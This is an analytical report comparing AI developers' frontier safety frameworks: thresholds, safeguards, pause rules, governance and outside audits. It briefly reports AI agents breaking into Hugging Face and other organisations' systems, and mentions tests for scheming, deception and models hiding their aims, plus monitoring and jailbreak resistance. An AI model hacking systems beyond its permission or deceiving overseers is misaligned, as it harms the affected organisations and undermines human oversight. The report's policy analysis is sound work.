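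Cohere mostly covers malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code, and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. It explicitly declines to cover radiological and nuclear risks, or models that act autonomously and copy themselves. Its reason, which SaferAI quotes, is that studies of these dangers are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". The evidence is thin, as Cohere says, but a developer can still address these risks without setting firm thresholds. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological risks, along with autonomous replication, in a separate list of research categories. It says these categories either need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously or matter mainly because they could undermine safeguards. Google DeepMind labels its levels for models that might undermine human control "illustrative". Both companies tell readers what they are looking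 for, though they promise little about these risks.

NVIDIA calculates a risk score from how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, and how easily someone could observe it. Its list of possible risks includes cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and large-scale discrimination, and a model's category depends on its capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy. This familiar way of managing product risks makes less sense for dangerous capabilities, because two models with the same knowledge of pathogens can get different scores if NVIDIA intends one for customer service and the other for laboratories. Someone who stole the customer service model could ignore its intended use. The score also combines several judgements, so an outsider who disagreed with it would not know which one to dispute.

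### The numbers that exist

OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement is one of the few capability thresholds that include a figure. Either of two indicators is enough to reach it. The early indicator is a research agent better than any human scientist, for which OpenAI gives no measure. The late indicator is a model causing a "generational" improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace the company can sustain for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation every four weeks, which implies that one took about 20 weeks in 2024.

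Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met through faster progress as well as through the replacement of its researchers. Overall AI capabilities must advance, or Anthropic must expect them to advance, at double both the rate it would expect without major AI contributions and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, in such a way that progress will probably keep accelerating.

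Anthropic explains the arithmetic in a footnote. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year, and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective, effective scale grows ninefold in a year. A year at double speed contains two normal years of progress, so effective scale grows by 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling the speed of progress is a much higher bar than doubling every researcher's output, since twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce progress twice as fast.

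The two companies' figures are hard to compare because OpenAI uses 2024 as its baseline, while Anthropic estimates what would have happened without AI. On speed alone, a company moving three times as fast as before would be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's lagging indicator. OpenAI also has a lower level, High, at which the model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. AI Lab Watch considers this level low enough that models below it aren't frightening in this respect.

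These figures are less useful to outsiders than they seem. Release dates are public, but only the company knows how long a generation took to build and how much of the speed came from AI rather than from more staff or chips. OpenAI's late sign also appears only after months of very rapid progress. Anthropic has clarified or revised its definition twice in 2026 and admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". One of these changes specified that a model has not crossed the threshold if AI makes research much faster but other factors slow it down enough that overall progress stays level.

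Magic's 2024 policy requires the company to put a full system of dangerous-capability tests in place once a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems. Outsiders with access to the model could check the score themselves, which makes this one of the most verifiable triggers in any of the frameworks. But the threshold only determines when Magic has to test for dangerous capabilities, since a good score on programming problems doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

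xAI's framework of August 2025, which the company has since replaced, contains the most exact figures of all. xAI had removed the capability thresholds in its February draft, and its criteria for releasing a model were these:

- The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, which xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.
- The model is dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a test that compares what a model answers when someone asks neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie.

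METR counts these among the capability thresholds, but neither measures capability. The biology test measures how often the model refuses, and a model that knows nothing can refuse as often as one that could design a weapon. Two models that each answered 4 out of 100 restricted questions would both pass, even if one gave useless answers and the other gave dangerous ones. A harmless model that answered 10 questions badly would fail. The criterion can be exact because it doesn't require estimating how much a model's knowledge would help an attacker, which is hard to do.

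It is also a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could get. If a model answered 4% of restricted questions and each rewording of a question were an independent attempt, someone who tried 20 wordings would have a 56% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the next, but attackers also choose cleverer wordings than those in a fixed test.

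MASK measures a tendency, which is sensible to track when the concern is loss of control. But the limit is very loose, since a model that lied under pressure in 49 out of 100 cases would have passed. Because the limit is a number, readers can at least see how loose it is, which would have been harder with a promise to keep dishonesty "acceptably low".

xAI's biology criterion sits awkwardly with another of SaferAI's findings, that no developer sets measurable thresholds for its safeguards. A limit of 1 in 20 on forbidden answers looks like exactly that. The explanation probably lies in how SaferAI defines its terms. It looks for pairs of indicators, one that measures the risk and one that measures how well the safeguards work, joined by a rule: if the risk reaches this level, the safeguards must reach that one. It also wants the developer to explain why meeting the safeguard level keeps the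 remaining risk tolerable. xAI had something close to the second half of such a pair without a first half to set it off, and gave no reason why 1 in 20 was safe enough. On a plain reading of the words, though, xAI is an exception to the finding.

### The case for words, and the reply

In SaferAI's detailed scores, none of the twelve developers got more than 50% for setting thresholds in words, and eight got 10% or less for setting them in numbers. None reached 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. SaferAI notes that developers often define thresholds with words such as "severe" and give no measurable condition, numerical or otherwise.

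Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds in 2025 because they offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts", as quoted by METR. Anthropic reached a similar view through experience, and in October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It reasoned that such tests might miss new dangers or trigger an alarm too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one.

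OpenAI gives a more technical reason for not using a single pass mark. A model that does badly on an easy test of biological knowledge is probably not dangerous, but a good result doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because making a weapon takes much more than passing the test. OpenAI therefore treats good results as a reason for experts to examine the model more closely. A single pass mark would make those results seem more conclusive than they are.

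A company can still name the test it uses today and the score that would worry it, then replace both, with an explanation, when a better test comes along. OpenAI already has such scores. Its Frontier Governance Framework refers to performance levels, set in advance, that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold, but it doesn't give the levels. Companies can also define severe harm in figures. The same document's definition includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

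Publishing the scores would carry some risk. Developers might train models to stay just below the threshold, or dismiss a test as flawed once a model reached it. SaferAI acknowledges that detailed commitments can also expose a company to legal liability. But a company that had published its scores would have to abandon a test publicly, while one that had promised only to watch for "meaningful uplift" could change its mind without anyone noticing.

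Thresholds defined in words can be hard to apply when a model gets close to them. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, a threshold in its policy at the time. Anthropic (2026) concluded that it could not, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model so as not to depend on that judgement alone. In its current policy, Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

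In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, citing test results and expert assessments. It confirmed weeks later that Astra did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company extended its monitoring of Astra after concluding on 7 August that it could not rule this out. The threshold contains no figure, but it worked, because OpenAI acted before it was certain. A rigid pass mark might have raised the alarm later if it had relied on the wrong test.

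However, an outsider with the same test results could not have predicted the decision. Part of the Critical definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI has not specified how many systems count as "many" or how well defended they must be to count as "hardened". If OpenAI had concluded in August that Astra was still at the High level, no one could have used the threshold's wording to prove it wrong.

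## How safeguards and pauses are tied to the thresholds

In an if-then commitment, the capability threshold is the "if". The "then" is a named level of protection that the developer must have in place before it deploys the model or develops it further. A complete commitment also covers the case where the developer can't provide that protection, usually with a promise to stop. This invented example has all these parts: "If a model can guide a biology student through making a known weapon, we will store it on computers with no internet connection, and we will not release it until outside testers have spent 300 hours trying to get weapons advice from it and failed. If we can't secure those computers within a week, we will stop training the model."

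SaferAI's researchers want developers to decide in advance which safeguards they will apply when a model reaches a threshold. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they argue that dangerous abilities may appear suddenly, before anyone has built safeguards against them. They found that developers tend to promise to develop safeguards without saying what they will be.

### Safeguards in general use and safeguards owed at a threshold

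Several frameworks describe safeguards at length without tying them to a threshold. Readers can spot this by asking what the developer would have to change if a model crossed a threshold.

Cohere has no capability thresholds that could trigger further safeguards. The Cohere clauses that METR collected in December 2025 list multi-factor authentication, penetration tests, blocklists, safety classifiers and human review, all of which the company already applies.

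Amazon promises that once a model crosses a threshold, the company "will implement a set of Safety Measures and Security Measures". But its examples are measures it already uses, such as screening training data and filtering the model's inputs and outputs, so a reader can't tell what Amazon would add if a model crossed a threshold.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) requires different safeguards at different thresholds. A model at the High level in biology needs tighter security controls, and safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company gets access to it. A model at the High level in cybersecurity needs both of these, and OpenAI must also guard against the model itself acting harmfully before using it widely inside the company. A model at the High level in AI self-improvement needs only the security controls.

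Safeguards in general use have the advantage of protecting people even if the developer notices too late that a model is dangerous. But they are weaker as promises, because a company that only describes its current practice can later drop a safeguard without breaking a commitment.

### One model in seven frameworks

The table shows what each developer would have to do if it had a model that had just crossed its biological threshold and that nobody outside the company had used yet. The assumptions are that OpenAI and Microsoft would rate the model High, that Meta would rate it critical, and that no other company has a comparable model.

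The table uses version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the version of OpenAI's framework still in force. The other rows use the wording METR quotes, which Microsoft, Meta and xAI have since replaced.

| Developer and version | Must happen | May happen | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Apply the High security controls. Reduce the misuse risk "sufficiently" before outside release. | Ask outsiders to test the safeguards | Which misuse safeguards to use and how well they must work |
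| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Argue in writing that the risk is acceptable and get internal approval before outside release | Accept less security than it recommends | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| G42, first version, 2025 | Reach the assigned protection levels, or restrict deployment and pause work on new capabilities | Offer the model in a restricted form | How to tell that it has reached a level |
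| Microsoft, February 2025 | Protect the weights against most cybercriminals and insiders. Bring the risk down to medium, or pause. | Release the model in phases | When a risk is beyond "sufficient" mitigation |
| Amazon, first version, 2025 | Add safeguards, test again, and hold the model back if they fall short | Continue development | Which safeguards to add |
| Meta, version 1.1, 2025 | Pause development and limit access to a few experts while looking for mitigations | Reclassify the model after adding a new scenario to the framework | How much security is "commercially practicable" |
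| xAI, August 2025 | Keep answers to restricted questions below 1 in 20 before deployment | Add other tests | What to do about a dangerous capability as such |

All seven developers' frameworks require some action before release, and most also require protecting the model weights. Only xAI's specifies how to judge whether the protection is good enough. It sets a numerical limit, which applies whether or not the model is dangerous.

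### Security against theft

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and use it unobserved, so security matters even if the company never releases the model.

Amazon describes its security in the most concrete terms. It keeps encryption keys in a service certified to a named federal standard. Engineers must belong to an approved permission group and log in with a hardware token from a company-managed device, and the computers that train models run in isolated networks. An auditor could check each of these claims. SaferAI gave Amazon 74% for its measures against theft, far above the company's overall score for risk treatment. But most of the measures that earned this score are current practices that apply to Amazon's frontier models in general.

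Google DeepMind and G42 do the reverse, tying security to capability but saying less about the measures. Google DeepMind uses the RAND scale, on which higher levels protect against stronger attackers. For a model over the biological threshold, it recommends Security Level 2+, a level it added to the scale, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. For a model that can automate AI research at the company, it recommends Level 4.

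The 2025 version recommended only Level 2 for biology. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, counts the change among the update's main improvements but finds that the company still relies on its internal judgment. The framework's wording supports this finding, since Level 2+ "may include" additional measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. In a footnote, Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for each level but not the concrete measures RAND lists. The company can also proceed below the recommended level if it "otherwise" judges its security adequate.

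Google DeepMind says it chose this level because the people who would gain most from a model's help with biological weapons have few resources, so they are unlikely to be able to carry out a sophisticated theft. Matching protection to the threat in this way is sensible, but it assumes that the thief and the user are the same person. A well-equipped group could steal the weights and post them online.

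G42 describes its security levels by the attackers they should stop. At level 2, it should be highly unlikely that a malicious person or organisation, including a state-sponsored one, could get the model weights. Levels 3 and 4 both require security that can resist concerted, state-backed attempts at theft, so an outsider couldn't tell which of the two G42 had reached.

OpenAI comes closest to combining a threshold with concrete controls. For High-capability models, it requires measures in six areas, including multi-factor authentication, approval by several people for changes to critical systems, and regular third-party audits. A large technology company should have many of these anyway. But OpenAI writes that it "will require" them, whereas it offers its misuse safeguards only as illustrations.

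Microsoft and Meta both tighten access as risk rises, but their commitments are less definite at the highest risk level. Microsoft lists measures for high-risk models, including encrypted weights, but says only that requirements for critical-risk models "will likely include" measures such as tamper-resistant workstations. Meta promises to prevent theft of a critical model as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". A company could use commercial practicability to justify weak security for critical models, which need the strongest security.

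SaferAI gave xAI and Naver 0%. In its 2025 text, xAI specifies an attacker, claiming that its security can stop a "motivated non-state actor", but it names no measure that would do so. METR found nothing in Naver's framework about the security of model weights. A lack of established science can't explain either gap, because both companies could have listed ordinary controls, as Cohere does.

### Protection against misuse

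SaferAI gave no framework more than 40% for its safeguards against misuse. The developers name many safeguards, including training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users and limiting access, but they rarely commit to how well these must work.

OpenAI sets out the reasoning in the most detail. To release a High-level model, it must show that every plausible route to severe harm is covered by at least one of three claims: users can't get dangerous help from the model, monitoring will catch misuse before it does too much harm, or the people with access won't misuse the model. The framework suggests evidence for each claim. For the first, OpenAI might measure how often expert attackers with given resources get past the model's refusals. For monitoring, it might measure how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

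OpenAI knows what it would measure and promises to identify an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. But it doesn't publish those thresholds in the framework, and it warns readers not to treat its examples as a checklist. AI Lab Watch thought the directions were fine but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

Google DeepMind prescribes a process in which staff develop safeguards, test them and assess the remaining risk. For a model over a critical threshold, they also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. External release has to wait until "the appropriate governance function" accepts the safety case. Readers can check whether a safety case exists only if Google DeepMind publishes or describes it, and they can't tell in advance which arguments would be rejected.

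Microsoft and Meta instead use their own risk levels to define how far safeguards must reduce risk. Microsoft's safeguards must bring a high-risk model down to medium, which for biological weapons means the model gives some help to someone who already has a relevant PhD. Meta requires mitigations to bring the risk down to moderate. Testers therefore have the fairly clear task of measuring the protected model on the same scale as the unprotected one.

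But OpenAI stopped rerunning its capability tests on the protected model and called the practice "flawed". The likely problem, which xAI's limit shares, is that refusals on a fixed test don't show what a persistent attacker could get. Amazon's test comes closer to the real concern because its criterion is whether safeguards prevent malicious people from *reliably* drawing out the dangerous capability. G42's level 2 has a similar aim. Neither company defines "reliably" with a number, so a safeguard that fails once in ten attempts might or might not meet the standard.

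Security and misuse scores differ partly because the problems differ. Security staff can draw on decades of standards (OpenAI cites four) and mostly need to keep everyone without permission away from the weights. Many of their controls are either in place or not. A misuse safeguard has to let millions of people in and stop a few of them, often when both groups ask similar questions. For example, a vaccine researcher and an attacker may want to know the same thing about a virus. New jailbreaks also appear constantly, so a company can install every safeguard on OpenAI's list and still not know how often they will fail.

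That is a good reason not to promise a particular filter, but it doesn't explain why frameworks set no minimum standard, such as how long safeguards must withstand expert attack or how quickly the developer must fix a breach. OpenAI published figures of this kind outside its framework in August 2026, when it described how it monitors its models during research. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the alert is top priority and staff can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. These limits apply to OpenAI's own use of its models, but a developer could set similar ones for public use.

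### When a developer must stop

If the protection isn't ready, the invented model should stay where it is. Whether its developer must also stop working on it varies.

METR counts conditions for halting deployment and halting development separately because halting deployment only keeps a model away from outside users. A thief can still steal an unreleased model, the model can cause damage while the company uses it internally, and developers can detect and fix some problems, such as a model that hides its aims, only during training. In METR's December 2025 list, nine frameworks have conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta and Microsoft have both. Amazon, Naver and xAI have only deployment conditions, and Magic and NVIDIA have only development conditions.

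G42's response depends on which protection is missing. If it can't reach the required level of protection against misuse, it must restrict deployment, which still leaves room for a limited release. If it can't reach the required level of security, it must pause further work on the model's capabilities. This makes sense because misuse safeguards matter when people use the model, but a model can be stolen before it is deployed.

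Microsoft's 2025 clause is broader. The company writes that "we will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, with the pause lasting until mitigation practices can address the risk. The firm commitment to pause both activities makes this one of the stronger clauses on paper. But Microsoft decides what "sufficiently" means, so it could avoid the pause by concluding that its safeguards are adequate. Amazon's commitment to halt deployment has much the same weakness, and Amazon could keep training the model during the halt.

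Meta's 2025 framework had the most detailed instructions for stopping development. If a model seemed to reach the critical level, Meta would pause development while it checked whether other barriers would prevent a catastrophe. If there were none, Meta would not develop the model further until it had found adequate mitigations. If there were some, Meta would add the new scenario to its framework and reassess the model, possibly at a lower level.

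This procedure let Meta change its threshold after a model had reached it, when the model's release depended on the decision, though checking whether a feared catastrophe could actually happen is reasonable. Meta replaced this version of its framework in April 2026.

Google DeepMind's framework lists conditions under which a model's risk is acceptable for further development or deployment. Work should stop if a model doesn't meet them, but this is only implied. Version 3.0 introduced the conditions with "for example", so the company could have accepted a model on other grounds. Version 3.1 removes those words, which makes the conditions firmer. For a model over a misuse threshold, though, only the security condition applies to further development, and Google DeepMind can meet it by judging its own security adequate.

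xAI's June 2026 clause, under which the company "may temporarily fully shut down" a risky system, allows a halt without requiring one. It also concerns only systems that are already running.

SaferAI gave no developer more than 50% for its commitments to halt. To score highest, a framework had to state what triggers a pause, what stops, and what must be true before work resumes. Anthropic's version 2.2 (May 2025) went further than most frameworks in specifying consequences. Under it, if stopgap measures failed, Anthropic would replace a deployed model with a weaker one or, if it couldn't secure the weights, delete them. Anthropic has since withdrawn its promise to pause unilaterally.

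OpenAI's clause for Critical models has already been tested in practice. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has *specified* safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Taken alone, this clause would let the company resume once it had written the standard down, although another clause requires adequate safeguards during development. The framework doesn't contain the standard, but OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

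OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical before it had made the update, which was still only a plan on 18 August 2026. By then, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown both to Astra and to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the threshold was not the only reason.

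Some training and testing of Astra met OpenAI's new security requirements and continued, while many other workloads stayed paused until the company could move them to better-protected systems. On 3 September, two days after confirming that the model was Critical, the company released it with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

The pauses considerably delayed OpenAI's research, but it is hard to say whether the company kept its promise to halt. The framework doesn't say what the Critical standard is, so an outsider can't tell whether the new requirements amounted to it. If they did, OpenAI was free to continue the work that met them, but otherwise it should have stopped all development.

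### When a rival has already released a similar model

If another company released a model as capable as the invented one but with weak safeguards, the marginal-risk clauses in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks could reduce the protection required of them. These clauses differ from the uniqueness condition in Meta's 2025 framework, which affected whether a model had reached the critical level at all.

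OpenAI may adjust its requirements only if it rigorously confirms that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. Its own safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's, and it must share information to support the claim that they are.

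Google DeepMind sets fewer conditions than OpenAI on taking other developers' safeguards into account. When it assesses the risk left after safeguards, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that its own release adds less risk if a similar model with weaker safeguards is already available. It may also treat its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models, whereas OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's. These clauses don't require Google DeepMind to announce that it has relied on the comparison.

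The argument for such clauses, like the argument for Meta's condition, starts from the premise that a company that holds back alone may prevent very little harm. A halt could even increase harm if it leaves the most capable models to less careful companies. Google DeepMind applies the same reasoning to security, writing that its recommended levels will be effective only if the whole field adopts them.

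The strength of this argument depends on how persistent attackers are. Suppose the rival's safeguards stop 60% of attempts and the developer's stop 95%. An attacker who makes one independent attempt on each model has a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 40% if only the rival's model exists. If the developer relaxes its safeguards until they stop 61%, the attacker's chance rises to 63%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out that change, even though the developer's safeguards would still be stronger than the rival's.

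An attacker who can try the rival's model ten times succeeds more than 99% of the time without using the developer's model. The developer's safeguards then hardly matter, as the argument for the clauses suggests. But if the rival later improved its safeguards, the developer would be left with the ones it had relaxed because of the rival.

This reasoning becomes a larger problem when several companies adopt it. If each needs to be only slightly more careful than the least careful one, a single bad release, possibly from a company with no framework, can lower the protection required of all of them. SaferAI's warning about standards weakening collectively applies even if every company follows its own framework exactly.

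OpenAI's conditions slow this process and make it visible. Competitors, journalists and regulators would learn that the company had lowered its requirements and could dispute its reasons. Google DeepMind could make the same decision in a risk assessment that outsiders never see.

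## Who decides, and what outsiders may check

The people who judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough usually work for the company that wants to release it. A framework can reduce this conflict of interest by dividing the decision among people with different jobs and by letting outsiders check the company's work. METR found accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks, but they range from letting OpenAI's board reverse a decision to having a Magic employee report to the company's board every quarter.

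### Who can approve a release and who can stop it

A release decision involves four roles: assessing the model, advising on the results, deciding, and overruling the decision. At a hypothetical company, a testing team might assess the model, a safety committee might advise waiting, the chief executive might decide to release it anyway, and the board might overrule her. If a release went badly, outsiders who knew who held each role would know whom to hold responsible.

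The developers' own staff do most of the assessing, so the table covers the other roles. It includes the eight developers whose frameworks describe some form of approval. A dash means the framework doesn't clearly assign the role to anyone. Anthropic and Microsoft have since replaced the versions shown.

| Developer and version | Advises | Decides | Can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders | Company leadership | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions |
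| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Internal teams and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | – (the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision first) |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | – | "The appropriate governance function" | – |
| G42, first version, 2025 | – | Frontier AI Governance Board, made up of senior managers | – |
| Naver, first version | Risk management working group | The board or its risk management committee | Nobody, since the board is the highest body |
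| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who send the test results with a recommendation | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | – (the board has general oversight) |
| Amazon, first version, 2025 | Testing team, which reports any crossed threshold | Senior leadership | – |
| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | Reviewers who judge the remaining risk | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | – |

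OpenAI's framework is the clearest about what happens when people disagree. If the Safety Advisory Group recommends more safeguards, leadership can reject the advice, and the board can reverse leadership's decision. The company's 2026 description uses looser wording ("may be reviewed").

Anthropic tells its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust about a release decision before acting on it. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Either body could object, but the 2025 policy doesn't specify whether an objection would stop the release.

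Naver has one of the lowest overall scores, but it tells readers more about who decides than Google DeepMind does. A journalist could ask Naver's board whether it had approved a model. Google DeepMind's framework refers to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying the people in it.

The other four late adopters give less detail. xAI's 2025 framework provides for "risk owners", people responsible for reducing particular risks. NVIDIA refers to separate risk management teams with the authority to intervene in development schedules and launch decisions. At Magic, an employee keeps the board informed about the policy and the model's test scores. Cohere mentions an executive role similar to a risk officer's but, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, doesn't describe it in detail.

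Some of the people who judge the risk also have a stake in the release. At Amazon, the head of the team that developed the model is among the executives who receive a report when it crosses a threshold. Meta's Chief AI Officer leads the company's work on the models he can approve. These executives know the models well, but they have more to lose from a delay than a colleague with no product to launch.

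High-risk industries often appoint an executive whose main job is managing risk. SaferAI checked AI developers' frameworks for such a role, and the median score was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for a similar but barely described role. OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored no better than most late adopters.

Seven of the twelve developers also scored 0% on internal audit. Internal auditors are employees who check whether their colleagues followed a process but don't run it themselves. They could discover that a team had skipped a required test and told the executives that everything was complete. Without them, the executives depend on the team's own account.

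### What the governance scores measure

SaferAI's governance scores cover audits, transparency and company culture as well as decision-making. Neither early publishers nor late adopters consistently score higher. G42 scores 38%, slightly ahead of OpenAI at 35%, while Google DeepMind scores 12%.

Each of SaferAI's four dimensions makes up a quarter of the overall score, so readers can estimate the other developers' governance scores to within about four points. Anthropic scores about 48%, Microsoft 28%, NVIDIA 25%, Amazon 22%, xAI 20%, Naver 18%, Meta 14%, Magic 10% and Cohere 8%. The early publishers average about 32% and the late adopters about 20%, but seven of the nine late adopters score higher than Google DeepMind. The date a developer first published a framework is therefore a poor guide to how clearly it assigns responsibility.

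G42's lead over OpenAI is too small to mean much, especially as SaferAI helped G42 write its text. Google DeepMind's low score is harder to excuse, because the company has more safety researchers than most of the late adopters and could state which committee approves a release without their help.

A governance score measures what a company has written about its committees and auditors, not how they behave. Two companies that each give a safety committee the power to block a release would get the same score, even if one committee had blocked three models and the other had approved every model within an hour. Scores could also rank companies wrongly, because Google DeepMind's unnamed decision-makers might be stricter than G42's governance board.

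To tell the difference, outsiders would need a record of the committee's decisions, including any releases it delayed and why. It would also help to know who appoints the members, whether they see the test results in time to act, and whether the chief executive can remove them. A company could publish most of this without revealing anything about its models.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

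Outsiders can test the model, test its safeguards, audit the company's procedure or audit its conclusions. Suppose a company concludes that its model can't help a biology graduate make a weapon. To test the model, outsiders would give it tasks of their own and see how much help it provides. To test the safeguards, they would try to get past the model's refusals. To audit the procedure, they would check whether the company ran the tests its framework requires and whether the right person signed the report. To audit the conclusion, they would check whether the results justify it.

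A procedural audit and a substantive audit of the same company can reach different results. A company that runs a poor test on schedule would pass the procedural audit, but the substantive audit might reject its conclusion. If a company reached the right conclusion but forgot a signature, it would fail the procedural audit even though the substantive audit might accept its conclusion.

In version 2.2 of its framework (May 2025), Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year of whether it had followed its main procedural commitments, explicitly excluding substantive outcomes. G42 promises an annual external audit. Both promises are fairly specific because they state how often the checks should happen, but outsiders still need someone to announce that a check took place.

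OpenAI promises outside testing rather than auditing, and with more conditions. Under its 2025 framework, outsiders test a model's capabilities or safeguards if OpenAI decides the release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, the company involves outside experts in evaluations "as appropriate", the same phrase as in the Seoul commitments. Both companies therefore decide for themselves when outside help is necessary.

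Both Anthropic and OpenAI have arranged more outside review than these clauses require. OpenAI had outside organisations assess how well GPT-5 could handle long tasks without supervision, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks, and whether it schemed or deceived people. The company says these tests supplement its own.

Anthropic has also gone beyond procedural audits. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, including whether the evidence supported the main claims. Much of that evidence was private, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models. METR indicated where private evidence had influenced its conclusions but didn't review whether Anthropic had good reason to leave this evidence out of the report.

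Even a well-placed reviewer may learn less than readers expect. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said that test results are hard to apply outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, added that results vary more in tests of several AI systems working together.

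Time also limits what outsiders can check. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

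### Who controls the findings

None of the twelve frameworks promises that the developer won't interfere with outside reviewers' findings. A company could therefore commission every audit it promised, keep an unfavourable report private and still comply with its framework.

Interference can also be minor. In a review of how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, METR (2025) disclosed that it had made one material edit at the company's request. METR had recommended that OpenAI give clear criteria for its thresholds, and it compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to show how the company had responded. OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR's conclusions didn't change, but readers lost a detail about how OpenAI handled outside criticism.

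Some contracts give developers more control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract, seen by a news agency, that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. A report on how to defeat a model's safeguards could help attackers, and details of how a company trained its best model could help rivals. But training details can be important evidence about risk. If a training method accidentally rewarded a model for deceiving people, for example, the evaluator might have to describe the method to explain the danger. So companies and evaluators can disagree in good faith about what to redact, and a company that promises evaluators independence needs a rule for settling such disagreements.

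### The promises of September 2026

Developers made much larger promises about outside review in September 2026, after models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. He wanted them to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access", and the company endorsed "editorial independence".

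Within a week, Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

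Accenture is a questionable choice if independence is the main aim. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. If Accenture published something damaging, it could lose its other business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation contract.

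OpenAI started with general rules for outside assessors, publishing four areas and seven principles (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives a company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Security researchers often give software makers similar time, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. A fixed deadline would stop a company from using the delay to bury a finding.

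On 29 September, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Half of these companies are early publishers or, in Google's case, the parent of one. The other half are late adopters, and all six accepted the same four commitments, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

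- Monitor models during training and deployment in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they don't hack other systems.
- Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
- Designate an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

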